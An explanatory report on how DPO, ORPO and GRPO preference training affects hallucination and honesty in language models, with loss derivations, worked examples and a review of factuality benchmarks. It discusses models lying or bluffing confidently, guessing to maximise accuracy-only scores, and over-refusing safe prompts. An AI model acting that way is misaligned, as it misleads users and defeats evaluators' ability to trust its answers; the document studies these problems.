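# Whether DPO, ORPO and GRPO Make Language Models More Honest and Less Prone to Hallucination, and How That Is Measured

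## What counts as hallucination and honesty, and how DPO, ORPO and GRPO train a model

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). It acquires most of its abilities in pre-training, when developers adjust its parameters so that it assigns high probability to the text of a very large corpus. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, attribute hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, to the difference between probable text and true text.

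Post-training follows pre-training and changes how often a model gives one possible answer rather than another. This report covers three post-training methods. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO, 2023) and Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO, 2024) train on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label saying which is better. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO, 2024) has the model write several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The original experiments tested DPO on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, ORPO on following instructions, and GRPO on mathematics. None of the methods was designed to reduce hallucination, but researchers have since tried to use such training to reduce fabricated claims and make models more honest. Whether they succeed depends on what the training rewarded and what the test measured.

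### Hallucination, factuality and honesty

Hallucination has no agreed definition. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that researchers should keep hallucination separate from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. A model that replies "I don't know" has not hallucinated, but a test that counts every reply except the right one as an error scores that reply the same as a hallucination.

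Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, define hallucination differently, as output that conflicts with the model's training data or with the text in its prompt, whether or not the output is true. In their example, a model whose training data stops in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and answers Tokyo. The correct answer is Paris, but Tokyo agrees with the training data, so the error does not count as a hallucination under their definition.

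That position is coherent but hard to apply, since few experimenters can search a model's training data. It is easier to use the broader sense, in which a hallucination is a false or unsupported claim that a model states as fact. Factuality is the degree to which a model's claims are true of the world, whatever the model believes. Honesty is saying what the model represents as true and admitting what it does not know. *Truthful AI* (2021) drew a similar distinction between an "honest" system, which avoids asserting anything it does not believe, and a "truthful" one, which mostly avoids stating falsehoods. Factuality and honesty do not always rise and fall together, as three cases show.

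The Tokyo answer is a sincere error, because the model output what it represents as true. The answer fails a fact-check and counts as a hallucination in the broad sense, but the fix is more recent data rather than more honesty.

A lie can happen to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example from Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, believes that his comrade Gris is hiding with cousins, but tells his interrogators that Gris is in the cemetery, where Gris turns out to be. Ibbieta lied, on the traditional definition, even though a fact-checker would have passed his statement. A model could do something similar. Suppose it answers a neutral question by saying that a firm's profits fell, then writes a press release saying that they rose, and they did rise. A fact-checker would find no errors in the release,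 even though it contradicts the model's own answer.

A model can also state a guess as if it were knowledge. Bang and colleagues describe a question about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, to which a model replies that the shop is known for its unique collections of novels. Such a guess can be correct. For example, a model asked for the birth year of an obscure poet may pick a plausible year that happens to be right. Its factuality score goes up, but the user still has no way to tell that the model was guessing, because it sounded confident.

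Papers disagree on whether a bluff of this kind is dishonest. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define lying as making a statement that differs from the model's belief, with the intent that the receiver take the statement as true. They call a false belief inaccuracy. A model with no consistent belief about the bookstore has nothing to contradict, so they record such cases separately and do not count them as lies. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) defines honesty more widely, as both self-knowledge (awareness of what the model knows and does not know) and self-expression (stating its knowledge faithfully). Under that definition, the bluff is a failure of honesty. Training against hallucination mostly targets bluffs, so a claim that it made a model "more honest" can usually be true only under the wider definition.

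All of these definitions assume that a model has beliefs, which nobody can observe directly. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal computations, can sometimes show what a model assesses to be true. Where they cannot, honesty has no operational definition, so experimenters use substitutes for belief. Ren and colleagues ask about the same fact several times without any pressure to lie and take the consistent answer as the belief. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) instead relies on the hypothesis that a wrong answer to a general-knowledge question is more likely something the model made up than a false belief it had learned. Correctness can then stand in for knowledge. The hypothesis is weakest for sincere errors such as outdated facts and popular misconceptions, so the paper limits it to ordinary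 trivia.

Kim and colleagues offer a behavioural test that gives a better idea of which errors training could fix. They reword a question, without adding hints, and check whether the model answers any version correctly. If it does, the knowledge was accessible, and the error is a "semantic illusion". If every version gets a committed wrong answer, the error is a "confabulation", and the knowledge is probably absent or out of reach. The labels settle after about ten rewordings, but a confabulation can still turn into a semantic illusion when somebody finds a better wording, so the labels depend on the prompts tried and are not fixed properties of the model. The distinction is still useful here because DPO, ORPO and GRPO shift probability among answers, and it is much easier to see how that helps a model that already produces the right answer some of the time.

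### Fine-tuning, preference pairs and reward models

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers and raise the probability of those answers. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. For one example the loss, the quantity that training makes smaller, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

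This loss uses only good answers and does not penalize any particular bad one. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred answers in a dialogue dataset. The probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers rose together, and some rejected answers ended up more probable than the preferred ones. The model was learning features that both kinds of answer shared. Training on true answers would presumably also raise the probability of fabrications written in the same assured tone.

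Preference training adds the missing contrast by using preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ (w for "winner") and a rejected answer $y_l$. The label may come from a person or from a judge model, which is a language model prompted to compare or score answers, and either can pick the wrong answer. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training that most modern DPO uses preferences labelled by a strong model.

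To learn from pairs, one needs an assumption about how labels arise. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, called a reward, and that the chance of a labeller preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing, and the derivation of DPO turns on this fact.

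A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Typically it is a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, and developers train it to make the observed labels as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, here over the pairs in the dataset. The "reward" is whatever quantity best predicts the labels, so it will partly track truth if labellers check facts, but it will track length and confidence if they favour long and confident answers.

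### From the reward objective to the DPO loss

In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model and then train the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for straying. They measure the straying against a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model as it stood after fine-tuning. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

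The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those in its training data, so a model that drifts far from the reference can get high scores that don't reflect the quality of its answers. The penalty also keeps the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

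Their contribution was to show that one can solve this problem on paper and skip the reward model. The argument goes as follows.

Write out the KL divergence and divide the objective by $-\beta$, which turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right].$$

Since $r/\beta=\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm, which puts $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ in the denominator. That would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1 over all answers. It does not, so divide it by its own sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The result is

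$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

and the problem becomes

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)\big].$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the model $\pi$, so we only need to minimise the divergence, which is zero exactly when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best model under the RLHF objective is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. With $\beta=0.1$, if one answer scores 0.2 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4.

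This solution is useless as it stands, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But one can turn the formula around and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Only the gap between two rewards matters there, both answers share the prompt, and so the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the probability of a preference expressed through two language models and nothing else. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and ask for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. That is the DPO loss:

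$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $\hat r_\theta$ is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, or $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for an answer. It serves as the reward, which explains the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. The weight is large when the model ranks the rejected answer above the chosen one, and shrinks as the ranking is corrected. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

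The loss depends only on the margin between the two log-ratios, a weakness that matters for factual answers. Lambert points out that the loss can therefore fall even as the chosen answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster.

### ORPO: preference training without a reference model

Hong and colleagues wanted to fold all of this into ordinary fine-tuning. They start from the length-averaged log-likelihood of an answer with $m$ tokens,

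$$\log P_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log P_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

which stops long answers from looking improbable merely because they are long. The odds of an answer are $P_\theta/(1-P_\theta)$. Write $O_w$ for the odds of the chosen answer and $O_l$ for those of the rejected one. The ORPO loss adds a log odds-ratio term to the fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}-\lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{O_w}{O_l}\Big)\Big].$$

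Two parts of this formula together make the reference model unnecessary. The odds ratio compares the model's probability for one answer with its probability for the other, so it needs no frozen copy as a baseline. The fine-tuning term anchors the model by pulling it towards the chosen answers throughout training. Developers save the memory that a second model would take up and skip the separate fine-tuning stage, but they lose an explicit limit on how far the model may move from where it started.

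Hong and colleagues give the preference term a small weight, setting $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 in their main experiments, and argue that a minor penalty on the disfavoured style is enough. The term's gradient includes a factor of $1/(1-P)$ for each answer. This factor grows as $P$ approaches 1, although their text describes it as strongest when $P$ is low. The term therefore pushes harder against a rejected answer to which the model already assigns a high probability, which is desirable when that answer is a confident fabrication.

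### GRPO: scoring a group of the model's own answers

GRPO is a reinforcement learning method adapted from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the language model, to predict the reward, so that training can credit an answer for doing better than expected. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced that network with the average score of several answers to the same question, which takes much less computation.

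For each question $q$, the current model writes a group of $G$ answers $o_1,\dots,o_G$, and a scorer gives them rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$. The advantage of answer $i$ is its reward relative to the group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

In the basic version every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage. The model may take several update steps on one batch, so let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the probability of token $t$ in answer $i$ under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. Each token then contributes

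$$J_{i,t}=\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\Big)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}].$$

GRPO averages $J_{i,t}$ over the tokens of each answer, then over the $G$ answers and over all questions, and trains the model to increase that average. Clipping limits how much changing a token's probability can raise the average in one batch. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, there is no further increase once the probability of a token in a good answer has risen by 20%, or that of a token in a bad answer has fallen by 20%. The last term in the formula is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model.

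Many later users drop that penalty. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) both omit it to encourage exploration, following a GRPO variant called DAPO. Clipping still limits each step, but without the penalty nothing limits how far the model moves over the whole of training. *Reasoning Curriculum* also keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer, because if every answer in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

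DeepSeekMath used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model with 64 answers per question, and the model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. Training improved the majority vote over many samples, but not the chance that at least one of them was right. The paper concludes that GRPO made correct answers more frequent among those the model could already produce, and did not add to its fundamental abilities. These results hint at what kind of improvement to expect from such training.

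### One question under all three methods

Suppose a model is asked, "In which year did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize?" The correct answer is 1911. In this example, the invented probabilities are 0.20 for "1911", 0.40 for a fabricated "1908", 0.30 for all other wrong years combined, and 0.10 for "I don't know". Each answer is treated as a single token so that length has no effect.

A labeller who knows the facts marks "1911" as chosen and "1908" as rejected. The table gives the loss for this pair before training and for two states that training might produce, with $\beta=1$ for DPO and $\lambda=0.1$ for ORPO.

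| State of the model | P("1911") | P("1908") | DPO loss | ORPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 1.74 |
| True answer gains | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 1.25 |
| Both answers lose | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.92 |

Before training, the DPO model equals its reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the first update pushes "1911" up and "1908" down with equal weight (0.5 each). The last two rows show that DPO's loss is lowest where the true answer has become *less* likely than it was at the start, because the fabricated answer's probability has fallen even more, by a factor of eight. In that state, 80% of the probability lies on answers outside the pair. The loss is the same whether most of that probability went to "I don't know", which would make the model more cautious, or to 1905 and 1913, which would replace one fabrication with several.

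ORPO ranks those two states in the opposite order, because its fine-tuning term penalizes any fall in the chosen answer's probability. At the start, its update is mostly fine-tuning with a small correction. It raises "1911" with a weight of about 1.09 and lowers "1908" with a weight of about 0.12.

For GRPO, suppose the model writes ten answers that happen to match its probabilities: two are 1911, four are 1908, three are other wrong years and one is "I don't know". A checker with access to the right answer gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each "1911" has an advantage of +2 and every other answer has −0.5. Training therefore makes the true answer more likely and makes "I don't know" less likely, since it has the same advantage as the fabrication.

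If the labeller instead prefers "1908" because it came with a vivid detail about the ceremony, the same formulas train the model towards the fabrication. DPO pushes the probability of the fabrication up and that of the true answer down, again with weight 0.5 each, and ORPO fine-tunes the model on the fabrication. In GRPO, a scorer that gives 1 to "1908" and 0 to the rest produces an advantage of about +1.22 for the fabrication and −0.82 for the true answer. All three methods are working as designed, because their losses contain only prompts, answers, probabilities, and a label or a score. Truth can affect training only through that label or score.

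The example also shows that GRPO has trouble correcting a confabulation when the model rarely produces the true answer. If the model gave "1911" with probability 0.01, about 90% of groups of ten answers would not contain it, and the model would learn nothing from those groups under this checker. Even with 64 answers per question, about half of the groups would not contain it. DPO and ORPO do not have this limit, since someone else can write the chosen answer. However, Bang and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Gekhman and colleagues that fine-tuning a model on facts new to it can encourage it to hallucinate. If a model learns to say "1911" without having the fact in any accessible form, it learns to state a year confidently, and it may do the same on questions where nobody supplied the year.

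### Offline and online training

DPO and ORPO, in their standard forms, are offline methods, meaning that developers assemble a fixed set of pairs and train the model on it. GRPO is online, meaning that the model trains on answers it generates as it changes. This difference matters for hallucination partly because a fixed dataset may penalise fabrications that another model wrote and this one would never produce, while online training penalises the model's own current errors.

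The evidence that this matters comes from outside the study of hallucination. DeepSeekMath compared two versions of a simpler method, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions. One version drew the solutions from the starting model, and the other, online version drew them from the model in training. They performed alike early on, but the online version did clearly better later, once the two models had diverged. DPO can also use on-policy data if developers sample its pairs from the model they are training, and Lambert recommends including some answers of that kind.

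Lambert sees a fairly modest role for DPO in 2026. Several open models of late 2025 used it or a close variant, including Olmo 3, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2, which then went through a final round of reinforcement learning. He says DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and thinks that laboratories with enough engineers get more from other methods. His lecture lists ORPO as one of a "zoo" of DPO variants. He thinks the choice of algorithm among them matters far less than the base model and the data, which is a reason for caution when a paper credits its loss function with a gain in honesty.

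### Judge models, reward models and verifiers

What GRPO optimises depends on the scorer. A reward model learns from preferences how to score answers. A judge model scores them according to a prompt such as "rate this answer for helpfulness". A verifier checks them against an external standard, which may be a reference answer, a document, or a test that a program must pass. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, compare the objectives for reward models and verifiers. With a reward model, training maximises the expected score $r(y,x)$. With a verifier, it maximises the expected value of $\mathbb{1}\{y=y^*\}$, which is 1 when the answer matches the reference $y^*$ and 0 otherwise.

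GRPO is a preference method only when its rewards come from preferences or from a judge model. With a verifier, it optimises correctness, and calling this "preference optimisation" is misleading. DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO, falls in between because it used a trained reward model, but the labels behind that model recorded whether solutions were correct, not whether people preferred them. DPO can also train on correctness despite its name. In DeepSeekMath's comparison of methods, a correctness rule decided which of two solutions DPO treated as the chosen one.

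Bhaskar and colleagues ran GRPO with a reward model trained on preferences, after first fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to reason before answering. GRPO raised the model's average on three chat benchmarks from 19.4 to 44.0. On PopQA, a test of little-known facts, its score rose only from 32.5 to 34.0, still below the 36.4 it had scored before either stage. A judge can therefore come to rate a model's answers much higher while the model's recall of facts barely changes. The result is not evidence that preference rewards damage knowledge, because the loss came from the fine-tuning and GRPO recovered a little of it.

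A verifier ties the reward to whether the answer is true, which helps with factuality but does not ensure honesty. A model that guesses the year of Curie's second Nobel Prize at random and happens to pick 1911 receives a reward of 1, the same as a model that has learned the date.

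## How honesty and hallucination are measured separately from helpfulness and harmlessness

A reward combines everything a scorer likes about an answer into one number, and many tests do the same. To find out whether preference training makes a model more honest, experimenters have to measure honesty separately from the other qualities developers want. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., Anthropic, 2021) proposed what became the standard list of desired qualities, that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless.

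In their scheme, a helpful assistant clearly attempts to do what the user asks. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory output and refuses to help with dangerous acts. An honest one gives accurate information, is about as confident as its accuracy justifies, and does not mislead people about its own abilities. This definition of honesty covers factuality and calibration as well as honesty in the narrower sense.

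Askell and colleagues recognised that helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness can conflict. For example, helping a user who asks for bomb-making instructions endangers other people. Helpfulness can also conflict with honesty. A student who asks for a source to support a claim may be happier with an invented reference than with a truthful reply that the model can't supply one.

### How an average hides a loss

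A small experiment in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) shows what happens when one score covers several goals. Pant trained OPT-350M, a small model that Hong and colleagues also used in their ORPO work, on Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset. The dataset contains about 160,000 pairs of answers, with one part for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, but none for honesty.

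Pant compared four versions of the model on 50 prompts for harmlessness and 50 for helpfulness. A publicly available reward model scored every answer. An answer counted as harmless if it scored at least −3 and as helpful if it scored above −2. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed.

| Version | Harmless | Helpful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42 | 22 | 32 |
| SFT | 48 | 56 | 52 |
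| DPO | 36 | 46 | 41 |
| SFT, then DPO | 44 | 66 | 55 |

DPO alone more than doubled helpfulness but lowered harmlessness from 42 to 36. The average rose from 32 to 41, so anyone who saw only the average would miss the drop in harmlessness. SFT followed by DPO had the highest average, and Pant writes in the abstract that it beat the other versions on every metric, but SFT alone was the most harmless.

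The harmlessness result is weak evidence about DPO, because a drop from 42% to 36% of 50 prompts is a difference of three answers. The result also depends on where Pant set the threshold. Fewer of the DPO model's answers passed than the base model's, but its average reward on the harmful prompts was slightly better, at −3.58 compared with −3.60. With SFT followed by DPO, more answers passed than with the base model, but the average was worse, at −3.68. The gain in helpfulness, from 11 answers to 23, is harder to attribute to chance.

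More seriously, the two scores come from the same reward model and differ only in the prompts and the threshold. An answer with a reward of −2.5 would count as harmless but not as helpful. The reward model had also learned partly from the Helpful-Harmless dataset, so it would tend to favour the kind of answer that the training favoured. Pant picked the harmful prompts by searching for the words "kill", "murder" and "rape", and limited every answer to 50 tokens.

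The experiment did not measure honesty. Pant's definition of helpfulness includes accuracy, but nobody checked whether the answers were true, so the rise from 22 to 46 doesn't show whether hallucination increased, decreased or stayed the same.

### Separate labels and strict priorities

One remedy is to label each quality separately in the training data. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a dataset from Peking University, includes pairs of answers that annotators compared twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed reply to a dangerous question can win the first comparison and lose the second, and the data records both results. The dataset also includes pairs with a single overall preference, for which annotators weighed the two qualities themselves. It again has no separate label for honesty.

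Developers who use two labels still have to decide what to do when the labels disagree. *SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) puts the goals in a strict order, with harmlessness or honesty first and helpfulness second. The model writes several answers to a prompt, scores each on both goals, and then writes a refined answer with the earlier attempts and scores in view. The method keeps the prompt only if the refined answer scores higher than every earlier attempt on both goals and the spread of the scores falls within set limits.

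The surviving answers become preference pairs. With $G_a$ for the primary score and $G_b$ for the secondary one, answer $y$ is chosen over answer $y^-$ if

$$G_a(y)>G_a(y^-)\quad\text{or}\quad\big(G_a(y)=G_a(y^-)\ \text{and}\ G_b(y)>G_b(y^-)\big).$$

Helpfulness matters only when honesty scores tie, so an answer with 9 for honesty and 3 for helpfulness beats one with 8 and 10. A further condition drops pairs whose scores are too close together. Training then uses a weighted form of SimPO, a variant of DPO that divides each answer's log-probability by its length and has no reference model.

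Huang and colleagues measured honesty with HoneSet, a collection of requests that a language model cannot properly fulfil, such as ones that need live data. After training with their method, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's honesty score rose from 6.30 to 7.75 out of 10, and its helpfulness score rose slightly, from 7.75 to 7.83. When they used the ordinary DPO loss instead, its honesty score reached only 6.36, and that of a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, fell from 5.81 to 5.72. These results are some evidence against Lambert's view that the choice among DPO variants matters little, although differences in tuning could also explain them.

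The scores measure only how well each answer met a description of honesty, as rated by GPT-4o. HoneSet is a reasonable test of honest behaviour such as admitting that one cannot see today's share prices, but it does not test whether the model invents facts when it answers ordinary questions.

Huang and colleagues' results on WildGuard, a set of safety prompts, make a better case for scoring helpfulness and harmlessness separately than any of their averages do. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone raised Llama's harmlessness from 8.22 to 9.79 but cut its helpfulness from 6.09 to 3.20. The plain average of the two scores fell from 7.16 to 6.50. Elsewhere in the paper, Huang and colleagues use a weighted average that counts harmlessness five times as heavily as helpfulness, and that average would rise from 7.87 to 8.69 here. The model counts as improved only if harmlessness gets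 more than about 1.8 times the weight of helpfulness.

Their full method did better on WildGuard, raising harmlessness to 8.85 and helpfulness to 6.22. But when they trained a model with it on PKU-SafeRLHF and used WildGuard as an out-of-distribution test, harmlessness rose to 9.29 and helpfulness dropped from 6.11 to 5.26. A strict order in the training pairs therefore does not guarantee that a model will keep the secondary quality, here helpfulness, on unfamiliar prompts.

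### False refusals and false acceptances

Harmlessness has two error rates. The false-acceptance rate is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils, and the false-refusal rate is the share of acceptable requests that it declines. A model that refuses everything has a perfect false-acceptance rate of 0% but a false-refusal rate of 100%, so neither rate means much without the other.

*XSTest* (2023) measures the second kind with safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. It pairs them with unsafe prompts in similar words. A model that reacts to the word "kill" will do badly on one set or the other. Pant's keyword search could have counted innocent questions like these as harmful.

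Refusal and abstention can look the same in a model's output but happen for different reasons. A model may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent even though it knows the answer, but it should abstain from naming an obscure poet's birthplace only when it does not know it. If a test counts both as "did not answer", safety training can look like an improvement in honesty. Researchers who study honesty therefore use harmless questions and measure two errors: answering wrongly when the model should have abstained, and abstaining when it knows the answer (over-abstention).

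### Misconceptions and claim-by-claim checks

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) was the best-known early test of truthfulness. Its 817 questions cover subjects that many people hold false beliefs about, such as superstitions, health myths and conspiracy theories. The best model at the time answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" qualified. The test also recorded whether answers were informative, so that models couldn't score well by avoiding every question.

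TruthfulQA is now mostly of historical interest. Its questions have been public since 2021, so later models have very likely been trained on them. Lin and colleagues also dropped many questions that GPT-3 answered correctly, which made that model look worse than it would have on a random selection. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) showed that, in the multiple-choice version, simple rules about the wording of the options could pick the right one 79.6% of the time without using the question. Even without these faults, the test would be a poor measure of honesty, because a model that repeats a popular myth may be making a sincere error. Its answers to questions about myths are also poor evidence of whether it invents details about obscure people.

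Long answers need a different approach, because a biography can contain thirty true statements and five false ones. *FActScore* (Min and colleagues, 2023) splits a text into short statements that each contain one piece of information, then checks each against a source, in their case Wikipedia. If $A_y$ is the set of claims in answer $y$, the score of that answer is

$$f(y)=\frac{\text{number of claims in }A_y\text{ that the source supports}}{|A_y|},$$

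and a model's score is the average over the prompts it answers. ChatGPT scored 58% on biographies. The average leaves out abstentions, so a model can raise its score by declining to write about obscure people. It can also raise it by saying less, since a biography that consists of "Marie Curie was a physicist" scores 100%.

*VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) deals with part of this. It extracts only claims that somebody could check, which leaves out opinions and advice, and it looks for evidence through web search instead of relying on Wikipedia. It also gives credit for the amount of correct information. Let $S$ be the number of supported claims, $P$ the share of claims that are supported, and $K$ the number of claims a good answer should have, which VeriScore sets at the median for that type of prompt. Then

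$$R_K=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}.$$

With $K=20$, an answer consisting of one true claim has $P=1$ and $R_K=0.05$, for a score of just under 0.10. An answer with 20 claims, 16 of them true, scores 0.80. Ranking the second answer higher despite its four false claims is strange if the purpose is to avoid fabrication. The formula weights completeness and accuracy equally, but a doctor or a lawyer may value accuracy more.

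Both methods use language models to extract and check the claims, so those models' mistakes affect the scores. Both also measure whether a source supports each claim, and the source may be incomplete or wrong. FActScore would count a correct fact about a local politician as unsupported if it didn't appear in Wikipedia.

### Short answers and the choice of denominator

Short factual questions are easier to grade. *SimpleQA* (2024), from OpenAI, has 4,326 questions with a single short answer, and a grader model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), from Google, reduced these to 1,000 after correcting labels, removing near-duplicates and balancing the topics. Its main score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score,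 55.6, when the benchmark was released.

The AI testing company Artificial Analysis released the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. A correct answer earns one point, an incorrect answer loses one, and an abstention earns nothing. The total, scaled to run from −100 to 100, is the Omniscience Index. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly.

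That definition differs from the share of answers that are false, which some people expect a hallucination rate to measure. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. Its errors are 10% of all questions, 16.7% of the questions it attempted and 20% of the questions it did not answer correctly. A paper could legitimately report any of these figures as the model's hallucination rate.

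The table compares this cautious model with two other invented ones. The F-score is SimpleQA Verified's harmonic mean.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempts | Wrong, of those not correct | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50 | 10 | 40 | 10% | 16.7% | 20% | 62.5 |
| Guessing | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% | 40% | 100% | 60.0 |
| Expert | 80 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 11.1% | 50% | 84.2 |

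A user who relies on the answers would choose the expert model, which is right more often when it answers. But its hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it, is two and a half times that of the cautious model, because it gives a wrong answer instead of declining on half of the questions it cannot answer correctly. The rate describes what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, so it is closer to measuring honesty than the other measures are. But it is misleading as a measure of how much false information people will receive. In November 2025, for example, Gemini 3 Pro led the Omniscience Index with a score of 13 and answered a little over half of the questions correctly, yet its hallucination rate was 88%.

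Ranking models by accuracy alone can place a model that guesses above one that abstains when unsure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a post by OpenAI, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. o4-mini got 24% right, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard of correct answers would rank o4-mini higher, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

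### A penalty that makes guessing a bad bet

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, 2025) argues that hallucination persists partly because most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. If the chance of being right is $p$, a guess scores $p$ points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so a model gets the highest expected score by never abstaining. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential evaluations and found that almost all of them gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

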